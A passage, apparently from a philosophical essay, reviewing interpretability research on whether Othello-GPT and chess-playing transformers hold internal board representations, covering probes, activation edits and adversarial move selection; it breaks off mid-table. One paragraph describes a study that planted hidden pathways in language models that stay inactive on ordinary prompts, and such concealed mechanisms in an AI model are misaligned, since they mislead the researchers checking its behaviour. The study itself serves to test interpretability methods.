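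Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes, partly because a probe can pick up a spurious correlation and does not show how a network arranges its information as a whole. Instead, they compared pairs of models by running both on the same games and fitting a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 100% when two vectors point in the same direction. For random games, the similarities ranged from 74% to 93% when they fitted the map to matching positions, and from 73% to 97% when they fitted it without information about which positions matched.

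Yuan and Søgaard seem too generous in considering this stronger evidence of a learned board than the earlier probes provided. The comparison does not use the true board, so two models could match because both record the latest moves or how far the game has gone. The models they compared had also trained on only 20,000 games, and between 24% and 38% of their top predictions in random games were still illegal, so what they shared is unlikely to have been an accurate board. The fully trained models' low error rates are better evidence that different designs can learn the rules, but they do not show what the models represent internally.

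A different kind of probe can say more about how the information is arranged. An ordinary linear probe for the whole board consists of 192 separate directions, one for each combination of a square and a condition. Nothing in it connects "mine on E3" with "mine on E4" or "theirs on E3". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe from reusable parts. It learns one vector *r* for each square and one vector *f* for each condition. From each activation, it computes a matrix *B* that binds squares to conditions. Its score for condition *c* on square *s* is

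> score(*s*, *c*) = *r*ₛᵀ *B* *f*꜀

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe.

We can learn little about Othello-GPT from the accuracy alone, because Lee and colleagues also reached 99% with artificial activations and with boards they had filled at random. To make the artificial activations, they gave each of the 192 combinations of square and state a random vector, then added up the 64 that applied to a board. Othello-GPT differed from both comparisons in the geometry of its square vectors. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were its neighbours on the board, a much higher share than in either comparison. The number of rows and columns between two squares accounted for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the random codes and 3% for the random boards. Othello-GPT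 must have learned this layout from the order of moves.

Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself stores the board as squares bound to conditions. If it did, its record of the board would have some of the systematic structure that Block noticed in beliefs about who loves whom.

### When the record changes

A probe that is accurate throughout a game shows that the network updates its record of the board, but accuracy averaged over the whole game could hide delays in updating. Li and colleagues sorted their nonlinear probes' results by how long each square had been in its current state. Probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had changed neither very recently nor very long ago. They inferred that the record is uncertain for a period after a square changes, and that the network later forgets.

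"Forgetting" is slightly misleading here, because a transformer computes a new activation at each position and loses an old disc by failing to recover it at the current one. Li and colleagues also used black/white labels, so it is unclear how much of the delay would remain with mine/theirs labels.

Mine/theirs probes lose accuracy towards the end of a game. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues also found positions where the correct legal moves could be read at an earlier layer than the complete board. They could not tell whether the network computes the board imperfectly late in the game because it has simpler ways to find legal moves, or relies on simpler ways because it has difficulty computing the board.

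Linear probes can also identify the discs that the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues trained probes to do this and scored them by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the real flips and reports few false ones. The score rose from about 75% in the earliest layer they tested to 97% in the later ones. This fits the account in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

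The cleanest test of updating comes from Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*. They chose 1,000 positions from random games in which the next move flipped exactly one disc. For each position, they found another legal move by the same player that left this disc alone and did not place or flip anything in line with it. The two games were therefore identical up to the last move. A correct record should label the disc "theirs" after the move that flips it and "mine" after the other move, when the disc still belongs to the opponent, whose turn it now is.

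The probe's readings of the disc separated in this way, by an average of about 14 on a log-odds scale, where each unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The probe had trained on most of the games involved, but it also classified 99% of squares correctly in games it had not trained on. Block's bucket of water would fail this kind of test, whereas in Othello-GPT, changing one move changes the record of the disc it affects.

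### Illegal moves

Othello-GPT never encountered an illegal move in training. Cao and colleagues supplied some, by replacing one move in a legal game with a move of one of three kinds:

- a move to an occupied square
- a move to an empty square that traps no discs
- a move that would be legal only if it were the other player's turn

They then trained linear probes on the activation at the replaced move. The probes distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. When the task also included identifying which rule a move broke, accuracy was 78%, compared with 25% for guessing. The legal and illegal versions of each game shared all their earlier moves, so the probes could not have relied on differences between the board positions in which legal and illegal moves occurred. The activation after a move must therefore carry some information about how that move fitted the board before it.

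Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples. They measured the distance between the activations at successive positions and compared it with the usual distance at that point in a game. From an illegal move onwards, the distance tended to be shorter than usual. A score based on this difference ranked a randomly chosen illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It worked better for moves that trapped no opposing discs (76%) than for moves to occupied squares (60%), possibly because a move that traps nothing leaves the network with less to update.

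The overall figure rose to 75% when Cao and colleagues measured the steps with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The scores for legal and illegal moves still overlapped heavily, and they left testing whether the link is causal to future work.

A person following a game by ear who heard an illegal move might conclude that they had lost track of the board or that the player had misspoken, and each conclusion calls for a different revision. The legality probes show that the conflict between an illegal move and the board is detectable in Othello-GPT's activations, but they do not show whether the model's representation of the board changes in response, or what change would be correct.

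### Decoding and the evidential role

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the probing results as striking evidence that Othello-GPT succeeds by continuously maintaining an internal representation of the board rather than by exploiting superficial statistics.

Decoding supports the view that Othello-GPT's board representations respond to evidence, as beliefs do, and it does so more directly than correlations usually could. When a pattern in someone's brain matches a fact, the match may come from something else the person saw or remembered. Othello-GPT's weights are fixed after training and its only input is the list of moves, so any difference between its activations in two games must come from a difference in the moves. If a linear probe decodes the correct board in a thousand new games, the moves caused the states it decodes.

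Othello is nevertheless an easy test of how a system handles evidence. The moves determine the state of every square, so the evidence always justifies certainty, whereas the search for a key in one of three boxes required degrees of belief. No legal move shows that an earlier one was misreported. A network could therefore meet the updating condition perfectly in Othello and still handle uncertain or conflicting evidence badly.

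Decoding also cannot establish that anything in the network depends on the state a probe reads. Hazineh and colleagues trained single-layer networks, the smallest of which still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes read the board from these networks about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer network, where they classified about 91% of squares correctly. But when the researchers edited the activations to encode a different board, the predictions did not change accordingly. The moves had produced a fairly accurate record of the board in these networks, but the networks did not use it to predict the next move.

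## Intervention experiments on Othello and chess models

Editing the record of the board does change the predicted moves in networks larger than the single-layer ones Hazineh and colleagues studied. Li and colleagues were the first to show this, using edits to the eight-layer Othello-GPT that test the use condition.

### How to edit one square

Someone training a probe normally keeps the activations fixed and adjusts the probe's weights until its answers match the board. Li and colleagues did the reverse. They kept a trained nonlinear probe fixed and adjusted the activation until the probe's answer matched a board of their choosing. Let *x* be the activation at the latest move, and let *L* be the probe's loss, which is small when the probe gives a high probability to the target condition of the chosen square. One step of the edit is

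> *x*′ = *x* − α × ∂*L*/∂*x*

The derivative gives the rate at which the loss would rise with each of the 512 numbers in *x*, and α sets the step size. Subtracting α times the derivative from *x* moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough steps, the probe classifies the disc as white instead of black.

One edit at one layer is unlikely to work, because later layers still draw on the activations at earlier moves, which nobody has changed. The full procedure therefore repeats the edit:

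1. Run the network on the game as far as a chosen starting layer.
2. Adjust the activation at the latest move until the probe reports the target condition.
3. Run the next layer on the edited activation. Part of the old record usually comes back.
4. Edit again, and continue in this way through the last layer. Then read off the predicted moves.

The edits worked best when they started at layer 4, which means editing five layers. Edits that start earlier disturb layers that do not yet contain a reliable board. When edits start near the end, the probe's output matches the new board but the model's predictions still fit the old one, apparently because too few layers remain to compute the new moves. All 64 squares share one activation, so editing one square could also change others that should stay the same. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for this, but it did not clearly reduce errors.

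The error score for an edit is the number of illegal moves among the network's top N predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. The test covered 1,000 target positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot.

| Target positions | Errors per case without the edit | Errors per case with the edit |
|---|---|---|
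| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Every illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors over 1,000 cases is 120 errors, so at most 60 of the reachable cases contained any error. For the unreachable positions, the maximum is 30. No game in training could have produced these positions, so the network cannot have memorised the right moves for them. It must have combined the edited square with the rest of the board.

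### An example after one move

Suppose Black opens with C5, which flips the white disc on D5. Black now has discs on C5, D4, D5 and E5, and White has only E4. White may play C4, C6 or E6. We then edit the network's activations so that the probe decodes a white disc on D5. White is to move, so in mine/theirs coding D5 goes from "theirs" to "mine". White's legal moves on the edited board would be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5.

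| White's move | True board | Edited board | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | legal | legal | traps D4 between C4 and E4 |
| E6 | legal | legal | traps E5 between E6 and E4 |
| C6 | legal | illegal | D5 was the disc it trapped |
| B5 | illegal | legal | traps C5 between B5 and D5 |
| D3 | illegal | legal | traps D4 between D3 and D5 |
| F5 | illegal | legal | traps E5 between F5 and D5 |

If the probability of C6 falls, the network was probably relying on the black disc on D5 to predict that move. This alone is weak evidence, because an edit that merely damaged the activation could also make a legal move less likely. A rise in the probabilities of B5, D3 and F5 is much harder to explain as damage. None of these moves is legal after C5, and all three need a white disc on D5 at the far end of a line. For C6, D5 mattered as the disc in the middle, so one edit would have correctly changed predictions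 that use the same fact in two different ways.

C4 and E6 are a check on the edit's accuracy. Both should stay likely, because the discs that make them legal have not changed. If E6 and F5 both failed to appear, we might suspect that the edit had also changed E5. If C6 disappeared and no new move took its place, the network would have lost the old fact without using the new one, and the edit would fail the use condition.

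A perfect edit produces zero errors here. The unedited network produces between two and six, because it ranks C4, C6 and E6 highest and its fourth and fifth choices are nearly arbitrary.

Li and colleagues also used such edits to find out which squares a prediction depends on. They took the network's top move, edited each square in turn and recorded how far the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered most were those that made the move legal. When a move trapped several discs in one line, only the disc next to the newly placed one had much effect. This follows from the rules, because if a disc further along the line changes colour, it can serve as the far end of a shorter line, and the move stays legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as we would expect if it predicts what strong players do as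 well as what the rules allow.

### Editing by adding a direction

Once Nanda and colleagues had linear probes with mine/theirs labels, they no longer needed repeated gradient steps. To turn a disc on D5 from "theirs" to "mine", they added a multiple of the probe's "mine on D5" direction to the residual stream at each layer:

> *x*′ = *x* + α × (direction for "mine on D5")

On 1,000 test cases, flipping a disc by adding a direction left an average of 0.10 errors per case, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction for a disc's square could also erase the disc, and this worked about as well as the gradient method. Erasing a disc is a more drastic change than flipping it, because discs flip often in Othello but a square never becomes empty again after someone has played there.

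Other edits tested how the network uses its record of the board. Linear probes can identify the discs that the latest move flipped, so Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs. If the network relies on that information, it should now predict moves as if the disc had not flipped. Errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49 per case, so the edit usually worked, though less reliably than editing the disc's owner. They also ran ordinary edits after move 30, where the network can sometimes compute the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore still uses its record of the board late in the game, even if it also has a quicker way to find some moves.

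Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a new copy of the network on 5 million games and found examples where an edit at a single layer was enough to change the predicted moves. In one failed edit, flipping A1 from white to black should not have affected the legal moves, but the network wrongly gave B4 a low probability. The probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlapped, so the edit had also turned B2 black in the decoded board, which made B4 illegal on that board. The network's predictions therefore matched the board the probe decoded after the edit, including the unintended change to B2.

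A probe that reads the board well does not guarantee that edits will succeed. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained the same eight-layer design on standard Othello and on three simpler games. In the first, players may place a disc on any empty square next to one of their own, and trapped discs still flip. The second keeps the standard placement rule but removes flipping, and the third makes both changes. Probes read the board well in every network, but each simplification made edits less effective. Edits worked much less well even when only the placement rule changed, although a player would still need the full board to know the legal moves.

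Brodjian and colleagues suggest that a network compresses the list of moves into a board only if predicting the next move puts enough pressure on it to do so. If that is right, edits succeed in standard Othello partly because its rules are complicated. A network that learned an easier game might keep an accurate board that its predictions hardly use.

### When the network undoes an edit

In one example, Li and colleagues edited the activation at layer 5 to change the colour of the disc on C4. At layer 6, before they edited the activation again, the probe's output was the original colour. After they repeated the edit at later layers, the original colour no longer returned.

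This looks like evidence correcting a false belief, since the list of moves still supports the original colour and attention gives layer 6 access to earlier positions, whose activations are unchanged. But there are other possible explanations. Nanda and colleagues, who also had to edit several layers to change the predictions, suggest that information from earlier layers may survive elsewhere in the residual stream. They also mention self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for damage to earlier ones. The gradient edit may also have changed something that only the layer 5 probe detects, leaving little for the layer 6 probe to pick up.

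An experiment by Baldwin helps to separate these explanations. Baldwin used the probe in reverse to build an activation for an entire board from a different game, instead of changing one square, and overwrote all 512 numbers with it. In about 28,000 tests, this worked best after layers 4 and 5. When the overwrite was made at too early a layer, the decoded board mostly returned to that of the real game. The overwrite left no copy of the real board in that activation, so in this experiment the information that corrected the record must have come from the input, through attention to earlier moves.

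It is less clear that the network detected an error. Layer 6 may add the original colour, "C4 is white", whatever colour the activation already represents. In that case, the edit came before the network had added all its evidence. Researchers could test this by comparing what layer 6 adds with and without the edit. If it adds the same thing both times, it is accumulating evidence as usual, but if it pushes harder towards white after the edit, it is responding to the conflict between the edit and the evidence.

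The later edits may hold simply because the later layers, which mainly work out moves, have less to add about the board, and because each repeated edit builds on the one before. Li and colleagues instead describe the network as more convinced of the new colour by then.

The network undoes edits to the record, which gives some support to the idea that the record has an evidential role, because it shows that the moves continue to determine the record for several layers. This does not directly test the updating condition, which concerns the effect of a new move, because the network is still processing the old ones.

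Baldwin also changed the model's record of whose turn it is, which a separate linear probe can read. Switching the turn from White to Black at layer 1 did not immediately change the decoded board, but over the next layers the network built a board that mostly fitted the new turn, with some squares wrong. The record of the board thus depends partly on the record of the turn, and changes roughly as the new turn requires.

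### Whether edits use natural values

The joint condition also requires that ordinary inputs produce the values researchers impose, and the C5 example meets this requirement only in part. In many games D5 holds a white disc, so "mine on D5" is a common value when White is to move. But D5 cannot be white immediately after Black opens with C5, because that move is legal only if it flips D5 to black, so no ordinary input produces this value together with the rest of the board.

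Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that the same thing can happen inside the activations. Suppose that the natural activations for some class fill a circle of radius *r*. One of them lies at (*r*, 0) from the centre and another at (0, *r*). If we take the first coordinate from one and the second from the other, we get (*r*, *r*), whose distance from the centre is

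> √(*r*² + *r*²) ≈ 1.41*r*

Both coordinates came from natural activations, but the combination lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that several common kinds of intervention also move language models' activations outside their natural range.

Such a departure can be harmless. If later weights *W* map the unnatural part *v* to zero, then *W*(*x* + *v*) = *Wx* and the network computes what it would have computed without *v*. The edit is dangerous if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use and that happens to produce the expected answer. Researchers would then mistake this pathway for a mechanism the network ordinarily uses.

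Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often this happens by planting hidden pathways in four language models that were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. They then used an optimisation method that searches for a direction in the activations whose replacement changes the model's answer, such as from "he" to "she". When the planted pathways drove individual units outside their normal range, between 81% and 100% of the method's successes on that task relied mostly on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on such out-of-range activity. In an unmodified Qwen model, about 30% did in one difficult grammar test, where the search had to avoid the most obvious directions. The distance between an edited activation and the nearest natural one poorly predicted which successes were misleading.

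Edits in Othello are less exposed to this danger than a search of that kind, because they use probes that researchers trained to read the board in ordinary games, not to change a prediction. But researchers choose the strength of an edit by its effect on the moves, and they often apply it many times. *MetaOthello* (2026), which repeated the linear edits in networks trained on several variants of Othello, warns that editing every layer "may over-intervene".

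More recent experiments have reduced the gap. Lee and colleagues used only target boards that they had checked were legal and whose legal moves differed from those of the original board. One of Brodjian and colleagues' methods makes the smallest change to the model's activation that brings the linear probe's output to its target. Another learns from ordinary games which activation corresponds to each board, then replaces the model's activation with the one for the target board.

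Cao and colleagues' pairs of games, which differ only in whether the last move flips a certain disc, would allow a stricter test. Researchers could copy the part of the activation that records this disc from one game into the other, so that the imposed value would be one that a real sequence of moves had produced. The copied part might still not fit with the rest of the activation.

Edits towards reachable boards are already fairly good evidence for the joint condition, because the same probe that tracks the board in ordinary games also determines how to make the edit. Edits towards unreachable boards are good evidence that the network can combine facts about squares in new ways, but they are a poor test of whether its ordinary states play this role.

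### Karvonen's chess model

Othello-GPT learned from random games, and Nanda and colleagues' methods reportedly worked poorly on the version trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there were too few human games. Many more were available for chess, and Karvonen trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer network on 16 million games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the larger collection of human Othello games. The networks read each game one character at a time in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character.

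Both networks played legal moves more than 99.5% of the time. They could not have relied on memorized games for long, because by the tenth turn none of the 100 games sampled matched any game in the training data.

Karvonen's linear probes classified each square into one of 13 categories, either empty or one of six types of piece belonging to either player. As in Othello, the labels depended on whose turn it was. The best probes got 99.6% of squares right in the 16-layer network and 99.1% in the 8-layer one, compared with about 75% for networks with random weights. Accuracy peaked at layer 12 in the 16-layer network and layer 6 in the 8-layer one.

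To test whether the networks used this board, Karvonen deleted pieces from it. In one example, the network was about to move a white pawn from C2 to C3. Karvonen subtracted the "my pawn on C2" direction from the residual stream, left the text of the game unchanged, and sampled five new moves. Over 5,000 positions, the percentages of legal moves were as follows:

| Network | Legal with the piece removed | Legal on the original board |
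|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 40.5 | 99.9 |
| 16 layers, edited | 92.0 | 85.4 |
| 8 layers, no edit | 41.0 | 99.8 |
| 8 layers, edited | 90.4 | 81.8 |

The rise from about 41% to over 90% is less impressive than it looks, because most illegal moves without the edit were attempts to move the missing piece. An edit that only made the network less likely to move that piece would remove these errors without changing its representation of the board.

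The last column provides better evidence. After the edit, the 16-layer network's moves were legal on the altered board 6.6 percentage points more often than on the original, so at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only with the piece gone. For example, a queen on D3 might move to C2, which the pawn there would have blocked. The corresponding minimum for the 8-layer network is 8.6%. These moves fit the edited board and go beyond not moving the deleted piece. However, the edits were imperfect, since deleting the pawn on C2 also made the other pawns less distinct in the decoded board.

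Karvonen also tried editing only one layer of the 8-layer network at a time. The percentage of moves that were legal on the altered board depended heavily on the layer:

| Layer edited | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Edits at the first two layers made the network perform worse than it did with no edit. Editing only layer 5 worked almost as well as editing several layers, while editing only the last layer had almost no effect.

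Players in human games also vary in skill. Karvonen trained probes to tell whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. The probes were right up to 90.5% of the time, compared with about 70% for probes on random networks. Estimating skill helps the network predict a particular player's moves, because weak players make different moves from strong ones.

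Karvonen computed a "skill" direction by subtracting the network's average activations on 2,000 games by weak players from its average on 2,000 games by strong players. Karvonen then added or subtracted this direction while the network played 5,000 games against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish. Some games began normally, and others began after 20 random moves. The table shows win rates for the 16-layer network, with draws counting as half a win.

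| Starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The random moves apparently made the network predict poor play, since the probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Increasing the skill variable restored much of the lost ability. More than 98% of moves remained legal in all these tests, so the network could play much better or worse while still following the rules. Some philosophers might treat the skill variable as a rough stand-in for desire, but the experiment shows only that skill and the position of the pieces are partly separate influences on the move.

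### Misleading the board instead of editing it

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 12-layer networks on six collections of random, human or computer games. Some learned to predict the next token in the usual way, and others to spread their predictions over all the legal options. Half of the networks were also trained to make the board readable by a linear probe.

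Different opponents then played legal moves as White to try to make the network respond with an illegal one. The most direct opponent chose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another chose the move that made the board probe least accurate. If the network relied on the board that the probe reads, making the probe less accurate should also cause illegal moves.

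The strategy forced an error in 54% of games in the ordinary network trained on 10 million random games, compared with 67% for random moves and 97% for the direct attack. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that in most of their networks, the decoded board had no causal role in predicting the next move.

The paper's breakdown of the errors makes this comparison less damaging. The totals include cases where the network wrongly predicted the end of the game. If we count only illegal moves, the board attack succeeded in 13% of these games and random moves in 9%. The board attack also produced more illegal moves than random play in 11 of the 12 networks trained on random games. It still did much worse than the direct attack, which succeeded in 45%, and worse than an opponent that chose moves to which the network gave low probability, which succeeded in 26%. So the link between misleading the probe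 and causing illegal moves is weak but probably not absent.

Two other results are harder to dismiss. Training the networks to have a readable board raised probe accuracy from 97% to nearly 100% in the networks trained on Lichess games, but barely improved their resistance to attack. When a network made an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the decoded board as well. For ordinary networks trained on the larger collections, only 14% to 19% of the illegal moves would have been legal on that board. (The paper describes this statistic in two inconsistent ways, but only this reading fits its conclusion.) So most of these networks' illegal moves can't be explained as legal moves on a mistaken board.

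Balogh and Jelasity also calculated which direction of change in the last activation would most affect the probe's error and which would most affect the next-token prediction error. The two directions were almost at right angles in every network, which suggests that the probe and the predictor rely on different parts of the activation.

### Whether the two chess studies conflict

The studies used similar networks, and one of the six collections was the Lichess data that Karvonen had used. The studies differed in where they looked for the board and how they tested whether the networks used it.

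| | Karvonen | Balogh and Jelasity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | all probed; edits most effective in the middle | last only |
| Labels | depend on whose turn it is | white and black |
| Test | remove a piece from the activations | choose legal moves that mislead the probe |

The layer at which an intervention is made matters most. After the last layer, the network only takes weighted sums of the activation to score each token. Whether a rook can reach a square depends on whether every square in between is empty, which a weighted sum of facts about the board cannot compute. If the network uses a board to find legal moves, it must do so earlier. The board may still be represented at the last layer but no longer affect the output, even if the network needed it at layer 5.

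Karvonen's own results support this explanation. Editing the last layer gave 42.5% legal moves, compared with 41.0% without an edit. Li and colleagues also found that edits to late layers of Othello-GPT changed the decoded board without changing the moves to match. The two chess studies therefore agree about the causal role of a board read from the last layer. Balogh and Jelasity did not edit activations or probe the middle layers, so their experiments cannot rule out that their networks used a board there.

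The different labels probably matter less. Linear probes with white/black labels failed in Othello but reached accuracies of up to 97% in chess, even without special training.

A more serious complication is that Karvonen's success rates come from human games, where a network that has learned which moves people like can stay close to familiar positions. Balogh and Jelasity found that the direct attack on their ordinary Lichess network succeeded in about 39% of games after openings from its training data, 67% after 20 random moves, and 86% after 60. Many networks also failed abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks lack an abstract board, but the networks may also have failed because they never learned to handle positions that late in the text.

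These failures limit how far we can generalise from Karvonen's edits. A network may use its board representation for most moves in ordinary games and still play illegal moves when an opponent looks for its weaknesses. Researchers would need to probe and edit the middle layers during these attacks to find out whether the illegal moves come from an incorrect board representation or from a failure to use a correct one.

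## How the board state is computed and how coherent it is

A simple program that follows an Othello game stores the board and updates it after every move. Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, cannot do this over a long game, because each layer can use only what lower layers computed at earlier positions. If the network finishes its record of the board in the sixth layer at move 19, only the last two layers can use it at move 20, so the sixth layer has to build the new record from less complete information. Othello-GPT must therefore compute the board by some other method, and if that method is poor enough, we would have reason to doubt that the result amounts to a belief about the board.

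### One local rule

Lin and colleagues argued in 2024 that Othello-GPT combines a large number of small rules, each covering only a few squares. Their working note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one such rule through the network. It involves A4, on the top edge of the board, and the three squares below it:

> If the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

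This is a reasonable guess about the board because a disc on A4 often traps the discs below it, and a disc that has just flipped counts as "theirs".

The rule depends on a *neuron*. Besides attention, each layer of Othello-GPT contains 2,048 neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum of the activation, and if the sum is high enough, the neuron fires and adds its own fixed pattern to the residual stream. The A4 rule works as follows:

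1. In the first layer, one neuron fires when the latest move is A4. Together with the token for A4 itself, it raises the weighted sum of neuron 421 in the second layer.
2. Three attention components in the first layer carry a signal from the position where someone played B4. If nobody has played there yet, another first-layer neuron fires and holds neuron 421 down.
3. If nothing holds it down, neuron 421 fires and pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

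In a sample of 50 games, neuron 421 fired when a player took A4, except in the six games where B4 or C4 was still empty.

In seven other games, B4 or C4 belonged to the player about to move, because the disc on A4 had trapped discs in a different direction. The neuron fired anyway and pushed the record the wrong way. Later layers corrected the mistake, but in six of these games not until the fourth or fifth layer.

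No single rule decides a square. In one game, the note measures how far each part of the second layer moved the record of C4 towards "mine" (positive) or "theirs" (negative). The three numbers are what the record held before the layer, what attention added and what the neurons added:

> −0.065 + 0.193 − 0.767 = −0.639

The record went from nearly neutral to clearly "theirs", which was correct. The A4 rule accounts for only 20% to 25% of this change. Two other neurons that push several squares in the same column also contributed.

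### Copying colours from earlier moves

Rules about the latest move cannot supply the whole board, since most discs were already there. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) proposes that attention copies each disc's colour from the partly computed records at earlier positions, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. In one example, the network's early record at move 18 wrongly showed D3 as white. At move 19, attention also drew on the record at move 16, when D3 had flipped to black, and this restored the right colour. A simplified version of the proposal correctly predicted the colour that attention would produce for 82% of occupied squares.

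Maar then tested whether individual neurons compute the flips. Maar matched neurons to rules such as "one disc lies between the new disc and C2, so flip it". For each move, Maar kept the neurons whose rule applied and set all the others to their average values. If individual neurons computed the flips by these rules, the remaining neurons should have flipped the correct discs. They did no better than when all the neurons were set to their averages, except in later layers, where the method left many neurons in place. Maar considers this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, but tested only one family of rules and could not exclude a programming error.

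If later positions draw on earlier records, training should favour records that are useful for more than the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports an experiment with "myopic" training, which adjusts the computation at each position only to improve the prediction made there, not later ones. Probes recovered the board much less well from a myopic Othello network than from an ordinary one. The myopic network was also worse at predicting moves, so its weaker board representation may partly reflect less successful training.

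### Neurons that read the board

Other rules work in the opposite direction, from the board to the legal moves. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues used decision trees to search for these rules. Each tree uses a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether E2 is empty, to predict how strongly a neuron fires. With at most four questions in a row, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in firing for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. When the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons made its predictions much less accurate, especially in the sixth and seventh layers.

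In a more specific experiment, Singh and colleagues used two patterns for each square, such as a diagonal line and a row, either of which would make a move there legal. They switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern, then compared positions containing that pattern with positions containing the other. The table shows how often the legal move lost most of its probability, for the 48 squares outside the middle of the board.

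| Probability left, compared with before | Pattern whose neurons were off | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Below 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The effect was much larger for the pattern whose neurons were off, so these neurons do use the particular lines that the trees describe. But the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in almost two thirds of those cases, so the network must have other ways to find it.

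Another result from Singh and colleagues bears on the joint condition, because if the network held two copies of the board, a probe might read one while the predictions depended on the other. They trained a probe for each square on the activations after the sixth layer, with 99.4% accuracy. They then erased the directions the probes used and trained new ones on what remained. Accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance if the three possible states of a square are weighted equally. A second linear copy in the same activations is therefore unlikely, though a nonlinear copy could have survived.

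### Whether a patchwork can occupy the role

For a functionalist, it makes no difference in itself whether one neat procedure or a thousand rough rules produced a state. Lewis's bicycle lock would still be unlocked when its slots lined up, even if ten small levers aligned them instead of one mechanism. People also come to believe that it is raining in different ways, such as by hearing rain on the roof or seeing other people's wet coats.

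The role does require the rules to share a common state. Suppose that 1,000 rules compute facts about squares and another 1,000 identify legal moves. With a shared state, each rule needs only one connection to that state, for a total of 2,000. Without one, every rule in the second group might need a connection to every rule in the first, for a total of up to a million. Rules connected directly in this way could produce legal moves without any state that represented the board.

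The evidence favours a shared record in Othello-GPT. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes many early circuits that together compute one world model, which many later circuits use. This would explain why editing a single disc in the representation can make some moves legal and others illegal at once. On this account, when the A4 rule misfires, the wrong answer in the third layer is an unfinished computation, and the record that the later layers use is the better candidate for belief.

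The local-rules account is a more serious problem for the tracking and updating conditions. Rules that work in ordinary games may fail in positions that were rare in training. Such failures would barely lower a probe's average accuracy, so we need to test for them specifically.

### Two routes to one board

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a network knows the state of a game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and is played until the grid is full. A player who picks columns at random, without looking at the grid, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are almost never full.

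They proposed two better tests. The *compression* test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. In Othello, the openings C5-C6-D6 and D6-C6-C5 are two such sequences. Every move flips the disc on D5, and both sequences end with black discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5 and white discs on C6 and E4. White can then play only C4 or E6. If the network allowed E6 after only one of these sequences, its predictions would depend on the order of the moves as well as the board.

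The *distinction* test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network can tell them apart. Different states can have the same legal next moves, so the test sometimes needs longer continuations. For example, White can play C4, C6 or E6 whether Black opens with C5 or D6. But White's C6 followed by Black's D6 is legal only after the C5 opening, because in the other game D6 is already occupied.

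Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave every move in it a probability above 1%. They applied both tests to Li and colleagues' two networks. The distinction test has two scores. *Precision* is the share of differences in the network's predictions that match real differences between the boards, and *recall* is the share of real differences that appear in its predictions.

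| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
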